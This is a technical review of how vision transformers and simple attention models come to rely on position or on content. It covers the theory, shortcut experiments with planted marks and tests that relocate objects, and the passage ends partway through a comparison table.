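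The proof covers a much simpler network than a real vision transformer. The network has one layer and one head, its value matrix reduces to a single vector, and a polynomial replaces the usual activation function. Training adjusts the attention scores directly instead of the position vectors that would produce them. The proof also assumes that the groups are small compared with the image and that stray features are rare. One version of the theorem assumes unlimited data and a value vector that already points towards the feature. The more realistic version starts from small random values and needs a number of images that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

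Vision transformers don't learn patch association from some datasets. Jelassi and colleagues filled every patch with random noise and used a small convolutional network to assign the labels. A one-layer vision transformer reached a low test error, but its position vectors did not reflect the groups that the convolutional network used. A network can therefore use spatial structure even when that structure doesn't appear in the similarities between its position vectors.

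In the simplified model, the attention scores encode position and the value vector encodes content. If a new dataset has the same groups but a different feature, training can therefore keep the attention scores and relearn only the value vector. This takes very few images, a number that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of patches, while any method that starts without information about the groups needs far more.

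#### Shuffled photographs

To test the idea on photographs, Jelassi and colleagues cut the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-100 into square blocks, from 2 to 32 pixels wide, and rearranged the blocks in the same way for every image. The vision transformer, with patches of 2 by 2 pixels, did equally well on the shuffled and the original images. Two convolutional networks did much worse when the blocks were small.

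The permutation proof predicts the transformer's steady accuracy. Moving whole patches the same way in every image only renumbers them, and the numbering does not affect how well a network learns if it starts with a random vector for each position. After training, the similarities between the position vectors looked scrambled, but undoing the rearrangement showed that patches that were neighbours in the original photographs had similar vectors, so the network had learned which patches belonged together from the images alone.

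The test images had the same rearrangement as the training images, so this result is not evidence that the network can cope with objects in new places.

#### How much accuracy positional attention loses

On ImageNet, a small vision transformer with positional attention got 68.9% of the test images right, against 71.9% with ordinary attention. The two also performed similarly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. D'Ascoli and colleagues got a comparable result with a different design, in which they froze the attention in the first ten layers at its convolution-like starting point and trained the small per-token networks as usual. Their model got 78.6% on ImageNet, against 79.1% for the ordinary transformer.

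So a network can recognise most photographs even if the content of the patches never affects where it attends. The three-point gap measures what content-dependent weights add in that model. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary vision transformer relies on position, because the positional version was trained separately and could learn to compensate. Both versions also read the content of the patches through the values, so a high score with positional attention isn't evidence of a positional shortcut.

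### Learning left and right

In the experiments of Yamamoto and colleagues, the network is supposed to learn position, so relying on it is correct. When one of their ten-pixel images contains two objects, the correct caption has the form "17 is on the left of 19". The main experiments used up to 20 kinds of object. The largest runs used 15 of them in training pairs and kept the other five for testing, so the network had seen those five only on their own.

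The paper analyses how the network tells left from right using the one-layer version, which has no layer normalisation, so the expansion into content and position terms is exact. In the head that favoured the right-hand object, the content–position term rose steadily from left to right, a pattern the paper calls an attention gradient. In the other heads, the term also rose towards the side each head favoured.

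The slope has to be steep enough to outweigh the network's preferences for particular objects. Let object $x$ be at place $a$ and object $y$ at place $b$. The class token's score for $x$ minus its score for $y$ is

$$\underbrace{q^\top W_K (E_x - E_y)}_{T} + \underbrace{q^\top W_K (P_a - P_b)}_{\Pi}$$

where $T$ depends on the objects and $\Pi$ on the places. If the objects change places, the score for whatever is at $a$ minus the score for whatever is at $b$ becomes $-T + \Pi$. The head prefers the same side both times only if $|\Pi| > |T|$. Suppose object 19 scores 1 more than object 17, and the right-hand place scores 3 more than the left-hand one. The object on the right then wins by 4 if it is 19 and by 2 if it is 17. If the right-hand place scored only 0.5 more, 19 would win on either side, and the head would track an object instead of a direction. For objects that have never appeared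 together, $T$ is unpredictable, so $\Pi$ needs a wide margin.

A head that favours the right then passes on mostly the content of the right-hand object, and a head that favours the left does the same for the left-hand object, so their combined output identifies which object is on which side. In extra tests, networks with only one head stayed at or below 50%. When Yamamoto and colleagues cut a trained network down to two heads and trained it further, the successful pairs had one head favouring each side.

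An experiment tested the role of the gradient by setting parts of the score to zero in a trained network and then running the network on the new pairs. The "query bias" in the table is a constant vector that the network adds to every query, and it contributes its own slope.

| Part of the score removed | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Content–position | 55% |
| Position–position | 81% |
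| Query bias–position | 81% |
| All three | 50% |

Accuracy stops falling at 50% because the network can still identify the two objects in the image but picks their order at random. Also removing the position part of the values left accuracy at 50%, but this doesn't show how much the values contribute, because accuracy was already at chance.

In a one-layer network, only the class token's scores affect the output, and the "content" in the content–position term is the class token's own vector, which never changes. The term is therefore a fixed slope across the ten places, although its name could be read to mean that it combines what an object is with where it is. The other two parts in the table are also fixed slopes, and attention uses only the sum of the three. Training happened to put most of the slope into the content–position term, but a network with the same total slope in the position–position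 term would behave identically.

The gradient also helps explain why more kinds of object improved accuracy on new pairs, while more arrangements of each pair made little difference. Five kinds of object give only 20 ordered training pairs, so a network might learn a preference for each. With 15 kinds there are 210 pairs, and a gradient that works for all of them becomes the simpler solution. A network trained with only five kinds generalised poorly and had no clear gradient.

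Some of the benefit of variety in this comparison may come from having more data. The program generated a fixed number of images for every ordered pair, so going from 5 kinds to 15 also multiplied the number of two-object images by more than ten, while going from 5 to 20 arrangements per pair only quadruples it.

The mechanism also appears in images with more than one row of pixels. On images of 4 by 4 pixels, a one-layer network got 98% on new pairs and had the same kind of horizontal slope. Yamamoto and colleagues also found slopes in the first layer of a fuller network with layer normalisation, but the split into terms is approximate in that network, and other mechanisms probably contribute.

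### Rotary embeddings multiply position and content

Rotary embeddings add no position vector to the tokens, so three of the four terms disappear in the first layer. Only content–content remains, and position changes its size. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, describe this as the difference between additive and multiplicative schemes. In their notation, the full table of scores is

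$$L_{\text{additive}} = CC + CP + PC + PP, \qquad L_{\text{rotary}} = \mathrm{Re}\left[(CC + CP + PC + PP)\circ G\right]$$

where $CC$ stands for the content–content scores, and so on. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry, and each entry of $G$ depends only on the offset between two tokens. The terms with $P$ are there because later layers can develop position information of their own.

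For a single pair of numbers in the query and key, the rotary score can also be written as

$$|q|\,|k|\cos(\varphi + (n-m)\theta)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation and $n-m$ is the offset. An additive scheme can give patch 4 a bonus even if the patch is empty. Here, an empty patch whose key is zero scores zero wherever it is, and the place only changes how strongly the network responds to something that is there.

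This doesn't prevent a positional shortcut. If the class token is at place 0, ahead of the four patches, its query can give an object at place $m$ a score of $5\cos((m-1)\cdot 60°)$. An object then scores 5 in patch 1 and −5 in patch 4. With empty patches scoring 0, the circle in patch 1 gets a weight of 0.980 and the square in patch 4 gets 0.002. The class token receives a bright signal when the object is on the left and almost nothing when it is on the right, which is enough to predict the label without recognising a shape. The score depends only on offsets, but the class token is always at place 0, so its offset to a patch gives the patch's absolute location.

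Yamamoto and colleagues found that a one-layer network with rotary embeddings and no position vectors in its image half can also learn left and right. They identified two ways it builds the necessary slope. In the first, the network adds a constant to every key. The embeddings rotate this constant by an angle that depends on position, so it acts much like a position vector. In the second, the key matrix maps all objects to nearly the same direction, so rotation affects every object's score in the same way.

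Gu and colleagues compared the schemes in a six-layer transformer, using sequences of made-up words. The first task was to find two special words and determine the distance between them, which requires both content and position. Rotary embeddings did best, with 92.6%, and learned absolute embeddings came second, while a network without position embeddings scored 3.5%. The second task was to count special words wherever they appeared. The rotary network scored 69.4% and the one without position embeddings 77.7%, so position information can hurt performance when the task doesn't need it.

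In the distance task, the rotary network handled position mostly in one first-layer head. Switching off that head reduced accuracy by about 60%, while switching off any other head made hardly any difference. Gu and colleagues call this the "single-head deposit pattern", and it did not appear in the counting task or in the network without embeddings. They also derive it mathematically, but under idealised assumptions about early training. A design that uses rotation to compute only part of each attention score spread the handling of position over more heads. Its accuracy was 88.3% on the distance task and 97.4% on the counting task.

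They also looked for position information in the tokens themselves. In every layer of a network with absolute embeddings, subtracting the position vectors from the tokens did more damage than subtracting random vectors of the same size. When they combined absolute and rotary embeddings, this difference vanished after the second layer, which suggests that the network had moved its use of position into the query and key matrices. The later layers of a rotary network might therefore contain few position features to edit. Large image models may behave differently, since Pawlowsky and colleagues could still predict a patch's coordinates from the output of DINOv3, which uses rotary embeddings.

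## What decides whether training settles on position or on content

A location rule and a shape rule both get every label right on a dataset that couples location with class, and attention can implement either one. Which rule a network learns depends on the training data, the initial weights and the order of the training images. Most of the theory is about models far simpler than a vision transformer, and much of it concerns text.

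### A model small enough to solve

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, calculated when a single attention layer does best by attending according to position and when it does best by attending according to content. Each input consists of two tokens, and each token is a list of $d$ random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. A fixed attention layer, called the teacher, produces the correct outputs, and a second layer, the student, has to learn to imitate it. The teacher mixes the two tokens with the weights

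$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x\,q_*q_*^\top x^\top\right)+\omega A$$

where $x$ holds the tokens as rows and $q_*$ is a random vector that the student has to discover. The softmax part depends only on content. $A$ is a fixed table of weights, in which each token gives 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other, whatever they contain. The number $\omega$ sets the mixture, from pure content attention at 0 to pure positional attention at 1.

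The student's attention weights are

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,(x+p)\,q\,q^\top (x+p)^\top\right)$$

The two position vectors in $p$ are fixed and point in opposite directions. Training adjusts only the vector $q$, which produces both the queries and the keys. The paper calls such weights "tied". The layer has no value matrix. Each token therefore reduces to a single number, $z_i = q\cdot(x_i+p_i)/\sqrt{d}$, and the score between two tokens is the product $z_i z_j$.

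Suppose $q$ lines up with the first position vector, so that the position part of $z$ is $m$ for token 1 and $-m$ for token 2. If we ignore the random content, each token scores $m^2$ with itself and $-m^2$ with the other, so its attention weight on itself is $1/(1+e^{-2m^2})$. With $m \approx 0.45$ this weight is 0.6, which reproduces $A$. If $q$ instead lines up with $q_*$, the student reproduces the teacher's content attention.

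Cui and colleagues found that these two possibilities correspond to two minima of the training loss, where no small change to $q$ lowers the loss. In the positional minimum, $q$ overlaps with the position vectors but not with $q_*$. The reverse is true in the content minimum, which they call "semantic". They found no third solution with a lower loss than both.

The ratio $\alpha = n/d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\omega$ together determine which minimum has the lower loss. The positional minimum is lower when $\alpha$ is below a threshold $\alpha_c$, and the content minimum is lower when $\alpha$ is above it. The threshold generally rises with $\omega$, because a larger $\omega$ makes the content part smaller and harder to detect. The calculation applies when $n$ and $d$ are both very large, and it agrees well with simulations at $d = 1{,}000$.

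The switch makes sense given what each solution requires. The position vectors are the same in every example, so the student only has to align $q$ with a direction already present in its input. The content solution requires estimating $q_*$, which has $d$ unknown entries, from $\alpha$ examples per entry. That estimate is poor when $\alpha$ is small and becomes good as $\alpha$ grows. More examples cannot remove the positional solution's error, because its fixed weights can match the teacher's attention only on average and miss how it varies from one input to the next.

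A positional rule can match some of the teacher's behaviour even when $\omega = 0$. A token's score with itself is a square, so it is never negative, while its score with the other token is negative as often as positive. Each token therefore attends more to itself on average, and a positional rule can reproduce that average.

Cui and colleagues also trained a purely positional model, which multiplies the two tokens by a table of four free weights. Learning four weights takes very little data, and the table ends up equal to the teacher's average attention. In the main example, this model beat the attention layer whenever the latter was in its positional minimum, probably because $q$ multiplies the tokens as well as the position vectors, which adds noise to the attention weights. The attention layer did better only above a second threshold, which was at least as high as $\alpha_c$ in every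 setting they tried.

The model doesn't show that more data would fix a positional shortcut in a coupled dataset. In the model, content attention beats the positional solution, which always leaves some error. If circles are always on the left and squares always on the right, the location rule leaves no error, and another million images from the same program would not change that. The model's "positional" solution is also milder than a positional shortcut, because the student still passes on the content of the tokens.

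The model has one layer and two independent tokens, with no images or class labels. In further simulations, the switch also appeared with correlated tokens and with separate query and key weights, though it took more data in both cases. Adding a trainable value matrix hardly shifted the point at which the switch occurred.

Similar abrupt changes occur in other attention models. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) found that softmax attention jumped from averaging all tokens equally to copying particular ones once there was enough training data, while attention without the softmax changed gradually. Because this change was from averaging to copying, the result doesn't directly show what decides between position and content.

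### Why the better solution may not be the one training finds

Training can end in a minimum other than the lowest one. In their simulations, Cui and colleagues started $q$ at the position vector to reach the positional minimum and at $q_*$ to reach the content minimum, but $q_*$ would be unknown in real training. When they started from random weights and trained with Adam, at $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 100$, some runs ended in one minimum and some in the other. With larger $d$, fewer runs reached the content minimum than the positional one, and many reached neither.

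They also showed two solutions in a slightly more realistic network, with one attention layer, a small fully connected network after it, and trainable position vectors. The task was to replace each letter in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so that A, B, B, C, A, B becomes 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3. The sequences had 15 letters from an alphabet of 15. In one set of runs, they prevented attention from using content by fixing the relevant weights at zero throughout training. In another, they did the same for position. Both versions reached nearly 100% accuracy on new sequences.

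In the positional solution, the attention weights were almost the same for every sequence, and the fully connected network did the counting. In the content solution, identical letters attended to each other more strongly. When Cui and colleagues unfroze the weights and trained further, each network stayed close to its existing solution. Ordinary training therefore does little to move a network from one solution to the other.

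*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) follows training in a closely related model, starting from random weights and using each example only once. At the start, $q$ is nearly perpendicular to both the target direction and the position vectors, with overlaps of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The loss is almost flat there, and most of the training time is spent escaping this region. Once $q$ has a small overlap with a useful direction, the rest of training is fast.

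They prove that adding position vectors can make the escape easier and never makes it harder, as measured by a quantity that determines how the number of examples needed grows with $d$. However, they count overlap with either the target or the position vectors as an escape, so a faster escape can be one towards position. For a teacher that mixes position and content, as in the model of Cui and colleagues, they conclude that gradient descent "is not always able to disentangle the two".

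### The starting size of the position vectors

The initial size of the position vectors also affects what a network learns. Ignoring layer normalisation, doubling the vectors doubles the two content–position terms of the first layer's attention score and quadruples the position–position term.

Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, varied the initial size of the trainable position vectors in a task that resembles a small Sudoku. Each puzzle is a four-by-four grid in which every symbol may occur only once per row and column, and the network has to name the symbol in a marked cell. The network receives the 16 cells as a flat list, so it has to learn from the puzzles which cells share a row or column. Ito and colleagues drew the vectors' starting values from a Gaussian distribution with a spread $\sigma$ between 0.1 and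 2.0, and trained a four-layer transformer 15 times for each $\sigma$.

Training converged for every $\sigma$, but accuracy on new puzzles was 96% for $\sigma = 0.2$, 89% for the default of 1, and 38% for 2. A network without position vectors got 33%, and guessing among four symbols would give 25%. So at $\sigma = 2$ the network fitted the training puzzles but learned almost nothing it could apply to new ones.

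The explanation draws on earlier theory of simpler networks. A network whose weights start out large can fit its training data without reorganising them much and tends to memorise, whereas small weights have to grow during training and tend to take on the structure of the task. The trained position vectors fit this account. Those that started small came closer to a sinusoidal embedding based on the true rows and columns, and across the values of $\sigma$, greater closeness went with higher accuracy on new puzzles (a rank correlation of 0.98 in absolute value). The sinusoidal embedding itself scored 98%, compared with 78% for one that numbered the cells along a single line.

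Accuracy was slightly lower at $\sigma = 0.1$ than at 0.2, so reducing $\sigma$ does not always help. Ito and colleagues traced the drop to Adam, because plain gradient descent did better at very small values of $\sigma$.

Position is part of this task, so the network is meant to use it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether large position vectors make a positional shortcut more likely when content would also give the answer. It does suggest that if large position vectors lead a network to memorise arrangements of symbols in particular cells, they might also encourage a per-position lookup in images. Testing this would require a dataset with scattered objects and a relocation test for each starting size of the position vectors.

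### Finding an informative token in a random place

Moving the informative object around changes what a network has to learn. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, made this precise with a task in which a single token in a sequence determines the answer:

$$Y = X_J^\top v_* + \text{noise}$$

The position $J$ of the informative token can differ from one sequence to the next. A shift along a hidden direction $k_*$ distinguishes this token from the others, and its component along a second hidden direction $v_*$, orthogonal to $k_*$, gives the answer. In an image, $k_*$ would correspond to whatever shows that a patch contains the relevant object, and $v_*$ to the property that the label depends on.

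Marion and colleagues derive the error of the best linear model, which has separate weights for each place. Take ten tokens, no noise, and a variance of one half for the answer, so that always predicting zero gives an error of 0.5. Their formula then yields:

| Place of the informative token | Error of the best linear model |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 0 |
| The same place 90% of the time, otherwise spread evenly over the other nine | 0.13 |
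| Each of the ten places equally often | 0.47 |

When the place is constant, the linear model reads $v_*$ there and doesn't need $k_*$. When the place is random, it has to spread its weights over all ten tokens and does hardly better than predicting zero. A few displaced examples may do little to discourage a fixed-place solution, since reading one place still removes about three quarters of the error in the middle row.

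A simplified attention layer solves the random version. It passes each token's component along a trainable vector $k$ through an S-shaped function to get a weight, which selects tokens. It then multiplies each token's component along another trainable vector, $v$, by that weight and adds up the results. If $k$ and $v$ match the hidden directions, the error approaches the lowest possible value as tokens get longer, provided the number of tokens grows more slowly than their length. Marion and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the two directions, up to a change of sign that makes no difference. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a special set of starting points, but in simulations where they gradually lowered the sharpness of the selection, gradient descent also succeeded from general starting points.

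*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to ordinary softmax and to sequences of varying length. With unlimited data, softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error, but linear attention, whose weights are proportional to the score and need not add up to one, cannot. In the version where the informative token is always the one with the highest score along $k_*$, softmax makes no error, while linear attention's error approaches that of predicting zero as sequences get longer. With limited data, softmax is no longer optimal, but it still outperformed linear attention in every setting tested.

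They also analyze the case where nothing marks the informative token. If it always comes first, the task becomes ordinary regression and the error can fall to zero. If it can be anywhere among ten tokens, even the best predictor removes only a tenth of the error. Random placement therefore doesn't force a network to search by content unless the content contains a usable mark.

These results show what the data require, but not whether a vision transformer will learn to use position or content when either would work. Neither model can test this, because the linear model can select only by position and the attention layer has no separate position vectors. Even the fixed-place solution reads the token's content along $v_*$. In images, it corresponds to a network that recognises objects only where it has seen them, which still uses more content than a network that relies on location and ignores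 shape.

### When position and content both fit perfectly

A coupled dataset does pose that choice, and Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed a text version of it in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. Each sequence contains a trigger token twice, and the network has to output the token that followed the trigger the first time. In the training sequences, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the two triggers, so the right answer is always in the middle of the sequence. A network can therefore get 100% on the training data either by copying the middle token or by looking for the token that comes after the earlier trigger (a mechanism known as an induction head).

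Kawata and colleagues calculated that one large step of gradient descent turns the attention matrix of a one-layer transformer into the sum of a position part and a content part. With 3 fillers in each gap, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5, so the position part links 9 to 5. With 4 fillers, it links 11 to 6. Each sequence length has its own position link, which only sequences of that length strengthen. The content part links the trigger to the token after it, and sequences of all lengths strengthen that link.

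The balance between the two parts depends on the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with $\ell$ fillers in each gap. The division by $\ell$ is there because tokens in longer sequences start with less attention each. If all sequences have 3 fillers, $R$ is 1. If the number varies evenly from 3 to 8, $R$ is 0.27. Kawata and colleagues prove that the network finds the content rule when $R$ is low enough, and that it fails on some sequences with unequal gaps when $R$ is too high.

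In this model, the vectors of different triggers have nothing in common, so one detector can't serve several of them. The content part has to divide its strength among the triggers, and the threshold falls in inverse proportion to their number. The lack of shared features may explain why this result seems to conflict with Yamamoto and colleagues' finding that more kinds of object helped.

Experiments confirmed the pattern. On sequences with unequal gaps, networks trained on a narrow range of lengths often copied the middle token, the error the positional rule would produce. Networks trained on wider ranges made this error less often. The same happened in a three-layer transformer with ordinary training, although the change was less sharp.

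If this argument holds for images, a program that draws training images should vary the places within each class even if it can't break the link between place and class. Suppose it draws circles all over the left half and squares all over the right half. To classify by location, a model that treats every patch separately would have to learn many links between places and labels, whereas it could learn to detect shapes from every image. But Kawata and colleagues gave each place a position vector unrelated to the others. In a trained vision transformer, neighbouring patches have similar vectors, so a network might represent "left half" as a single feature and learn the location rule from all the images at once, in which case spreading the objects would help much less.

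### What the network learns first

In the examples so far, the training distribution stayed fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed it partway through training in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. Their cue was texture, not position. They drew four shapes with four textures, made shape the label, and varied how often each shape appeared with its matching texture. Then they ran a conflict test that put the texture of one class on the shape of another.

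A small vision transformer with ordinary training scored 100% on matched images and 3.8% on conflicting ones, where it chose the texture's class 93.7% of the time. When training began with a mix of images that emphasised structure, accuracy on conflicting images rose to 64.3%, and the network chose the texture's class only 12.8% of the time. For a small convolutional network, starting with random textures raised accuracy on conflicting images from 5.6% to 81.2%.

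Park and colleagues also began training with degraded images in which texture still predicted the label, but this helped less than training programs that made texture less predictive. The benefit depended on how reliably the cue predicted the label, and blurring a cue does not necessarily make it less reliable.

The benefit disappeared with later training on a strong shortcut. Park and colleagues overlaid textures on CIFAR-10 photographs and trained two convolutional networks on them, at first with textures that matched the class no more often than chance. After this stage, accuracy on images whose texture and photograph conflicted averaged 30.5%. It fell to 4.7% after one pass through images in which texture was a strong cue, and to zero after 48 passes.

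For this to carry over to position, the early images would have to make location useless for predicting the label. The structural images alone would not do that, because the silhouette of a circle on the left is still on the left. The equivalent of random textures would be circles and squares scattered over the whole image, so that only shape predicts the label. The network would also have to learn a shape detector that works at every position. If it learned a separate lookup for each position instead, it might still fail a relocation test in places the early images didn't cover.

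Texture and position also reach the network differently. Texture comes from the pixels, as shape does, whereas a location rule has to combine a patch's position vector with the fact that something is there. The texture results don't show which of these a vision transformer learns faster. If position behaves like texture, a designer who scatters the objects early in training and then returns them to fixed places should expect the shortcut to come back. To prevent that, they would need to keep some images with scattered objects in the training set until the end.

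## Removing the position cue and moving the objects

An experimenter can test whether a network relies on location by deleting or moving whatever carries the position cue. Deletion works only if the cue is separate from the object. When a circle always appears on the left, for example, the circle itself carries the cue, and deleting it leaves nothing to recognise. Experimenters who want to use deletion therefore add a separate cue, such as a small mark unrelated to the picture's subject.

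### A white square for each class

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, added a white 4-by-4-pixel square to every training image in four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10. The squares were identical except for their position, which depended on the image's class. The rest of the image still showed the class, so a network could use either the square's position or the image's original content.

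They trained vision transformers, convolutional networks and fully connected networks, then tested each on images with and without the squares. They measured reliance on the shortcut as the difference between the two accuracies.

Accuracy was nearly perfect with the squares and much lower without them. Vision transformers with position vectors lost the most accuracy, fully connected networks less, and convolutional networks the least. Transformers without position vectors came close to the convolutional networks. The drop was larger at higher learning rates, and Suhail and colleagues suggest that lower rates let a network explore more features before it settles on the square. They present these results in graphs without stating the values. They also reconstructed training images from the networks' weights. The transformers' reconstructions showed almost only the shortcut, while the convolutional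 networks' reconstructions kept parts of the original picture.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of positional encodings. According to the abstract, transformers, "particularly those without positional encodings", ignore the picture almost entirely, but in the results and conclusion the transformers with positional encodings are the worst. The results section is more believable because it describes the measurements directly, and because a transformer without positional encodings has fewer sources of information about where the square is.

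The abstract's version is still possible, since a square's offset from the token grid can reveal its location without any position vector. Suppose a 32 by 32 pixel image is divided into tokens of 8 by 8 pixels, with the square for cats in the upper left corner of one token and the square for dogs in the lower right corner of another. The two tokens get different vectors, so the network can distinguish the classes without knowing which token contains the square. If the tokens were 4 by 4 pixels and the squares were aligned to them, every square would produce the same all-white token. The paper doesn't give the token size, so we can't tell how much location information its transformers without position vectors still had. An experimenter can remove this cue by giving every square the same offset from the token grid.

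### A single pixel

In the earlier paper *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted to protect photographs from unauthorised use by changing only one pixel in each, so that networks trained on them would fail on ordinary images. For each class in CIFAR-10, they searched all 1,024 pixel locations and eight extreme colours for the combination that differed most, and most consistently, from the original images. They then gave that pixel that colour in every training image of the class.

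ResNet-18, a convolutional network, scored 94.0% on ordinary test images after training on the original photographs, but 15.6% after training on the altered ones. Guessing gives 10%. Two small vision transformers fell from 87.5% and 89.0% to about 18%, and two larger convolutional networks fell to between 11% and 13%. The transformers were no worse than most of the convolutional networks, which conflicts with the ranking Suhail and colleagues found.

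The two studies planted different cues, but training settings may also explain some of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for the convolutional networks and 0.0005 for the transformers, with different optimisers. If the learning rate affects how strongly a network relies on a shortcut, as Suhail and colleagues report, testing each architecture at only one setting mixes the effect of the architecture with the effect of the settings.

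The altered pixel indicates the class by both its location and its colour. ResNet-18 scored 46.2% on ordinary images when Wu and colleagues kept the location but randomised the colour, and 85.3% when they kept the colour but varied the location. Location was therefore the stronger cue, although neither cue alone lowered accuracy nearly as much as both together.

Random crops and flips, which are standard in training and move the pixel around, did not remove the shortcut. The usual crop for CIFAR-10 shifts an image by at most four pixels. Suppose the columns are numbered 0 to 31, with the pixel for cats in column 4 and the pixel for dogs in column 13. Shifting and mirroring can put the cat pixel only in columns 0 to 8 or 23 to 31, and the dog pixel only in columns 9 to 22. These ranges don't overlap, so location still predicts the class perfectly.

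Stronger changes to the training images helped more. Blanking out a random square in each image raised accuracy to 61.7%, a set of random distortions raised it to 71.2%, and using both raised it to 79.7%. A ResNet-18 that had first learned to recognise the ten classes from clean photographs still adopted the shortcut when Wu and colleagues continued its training on altered images, much as Park and colleagues' networks went back to relying on texture.

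### Why moving a cue tells us more than deleting it

A deletion test misses a network that recognises the picture but gives more weight to location. Suppose such a network adds up evidence for each class. The picture adds 1 point to the correct class, and the white square adds 3 points to the class whose place it occupies. Without the square, only the correct class gets a point, so the network classifies every picture correctly and the test shows no reliance on location. If the square moves to another class's place, that class wins by 3 points to 1, and the network classifies every picture incorrectly.

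A large drop in accuracy after deletion is also ambiguous. The network may never have learned to recognise the pictures, or it may recognise them poorly only because every training image contained a square. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, studied patch-like marks in convolutional networks and found that a key cause of the lost accuracy was that the networks forgot features unrelated to the shortcut. Accuracy without the mark therefore depends on how well the network has retained other features, as well as on how strongly it relies on the mark.

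Wu and colleagues measured the pixel's influence more directly with a conflict test. They transferred the pixel change from one image to another, so that the pixel and the picture usually indicated different classes. ResNet-18 chose the pixel's class in 72.4% of cases, while a network trained on clean images chose it in 9.8%, about the rate expected by chance. The 72.4% may be an underestimate of the pixel's influence, because they transferred the difference between the old and new colours, so the pixel didn't always have its usual colour in the new picture.

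### Placing objects at random

Placing objects at random during training removes the position cue. In a test, random placement puts objects where the location rule gives the wrong answer or no answer.

The program should choose an object's place from the same distribution for every class. In a small dataset, choosing class and place independently can still leave a link between them in the training images. If 392 images of circles and squares are spread over 196 places, with two images in each, about half the places will contain two images of the same class. A network that memorises one answer per place then gets about 75% of the training images right, but only 50% of new ones. With 33 images per place, it still gets about 57% of the training images right. The program can avoid this by putting equal numbers of circles and squares in every place.

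Some locations should stay empty during training so that the experimenter can use them for the relocation test. Neighbouring patches usually end up with similar position vectors, so a large empty region, like the quarter of the canvas that Biscione and Bowers left out, is a harder test than an isolated held-out patch surrounded by trained ones.

The results should give accuracy for each place, because an average can hide local failures. If a network is at chance in telling circles from squares in 20 of the 196 places and is perfect in the rest, its average accuracy is still 95%.

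### Accuracy across the image

Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *CIVET*, mapped accuracy this way for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Each test image showed one object in a cell of a 9-by-9 grid. They placed 72 objects, covering every combination of four shapes, six colours and three surface finishes, in each of the 81 cells, making 5,832 images. Because every cell was tested with the same objects, differences in accuracy between cells can't come from some cells having harder objects.

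LLaVA-NeXT 13B identified the shape correctly in 97% of the images. Its accuracy was 100% in almost every cell in the lower part of the image, but only 83% in one top corner and 90% in the other. On whether a surface was matte or glossy, a task where guessing would give 50%, its accuracy was 81% near the centre and fell to 45% towards the corners. Another model, Molmo, identified shapes almost perfectly everywhere except in the top right cell.

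These maps don't show a positional shortcut. The four shapes are equally common, so a model that named the same shape for every object in a cell would score 25% there. LLaVA-NeXT scores higher than that even in its worst corner, so it must use the object's appearance. It may be less accurate there because few training images had objects in those places.

The cause may lie outside the vision transformer. LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo both start from CLIP's image encoder, but LLaVA-NeXT's developers trained only the layer connecting the encoder to the language model, while Molmo's developers trained the whole system. Rizzoli and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the data used to train LLaVA-NeXT's connecting layer, because the 7B and 13B versions both have it.

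Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) did something similar with photographs in an older dataset, *SI-SCORE*. They cut out 614 objects, pasted them onto plain backgrounds, and tested classifiers with the objects centred at 441 locations. Vision transformers retained more of their accuracy near the edges than convolutional networks with similar overall accuracy. Yung and colleagues suggest that this is because convolutional networks add zeros around the image and transformers don't. Some loss near the edges is unavoidable, since up to three quarters of an object centred in a corner lies outside the image. But all models were tested on the same cropped objects, so cropping alone can't explain the difference between them.

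### What a drop after relocation can mean

A network that classifies circles and squares with 100% accuracy in positions it saw during training, but 50% in held-out positions, may be using a positional shortcut or a per-position lookup. Or it may have a shape detector that works everywhere, but position vectors that interfere with its answer in the held-out positions.

This interference can occur in a classifier that outputs "circle" if a score is positive and "square" if it is negative. In this example, the circle's shape contributes +1 to the score and the square's contributes −1, wherever they are. The position vector also contributes to the score, and training pushes its contribution towards zero wherever both shapes appear, because otherwise it would cause errors. Training doesn't correct the contribution of a place that was always empty, so it might be +1.5. A circle there scores 2.5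 and a square 0.5, so the network classifies both as circles. Accuracy is 50%, even though the two scores are as far apart as before.

The four-patch attention example has the same weakness. With an object in patch $k$, the class token's output contains $(a-b)P_k$, where $P_k$ is the patch's position vector, $a$ is the attention weight of the occupied patch and $b$ is the weight of each empty one. If patch $k$ was empty in every training image, $P_k$ only entered the output with the small constant weight $b$, so the classifier was never trained to ignore a larger $P_k$ component. Sinusoidal vectors don't fully solve this, because the classifier still wasn't trained on the vector for patch $k$ together with an object.

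Comparing the scores of different objects in the same new place helps to separate the three explanations:

| What the network has learned | Likely answer in a new place | Does the score differ between a circle and a square there? |
|---|---|---|
| Positional shortcut | The label of trained places with similar position vectors | No |
| Per-position lookup | A default label, since no detector responds | No |
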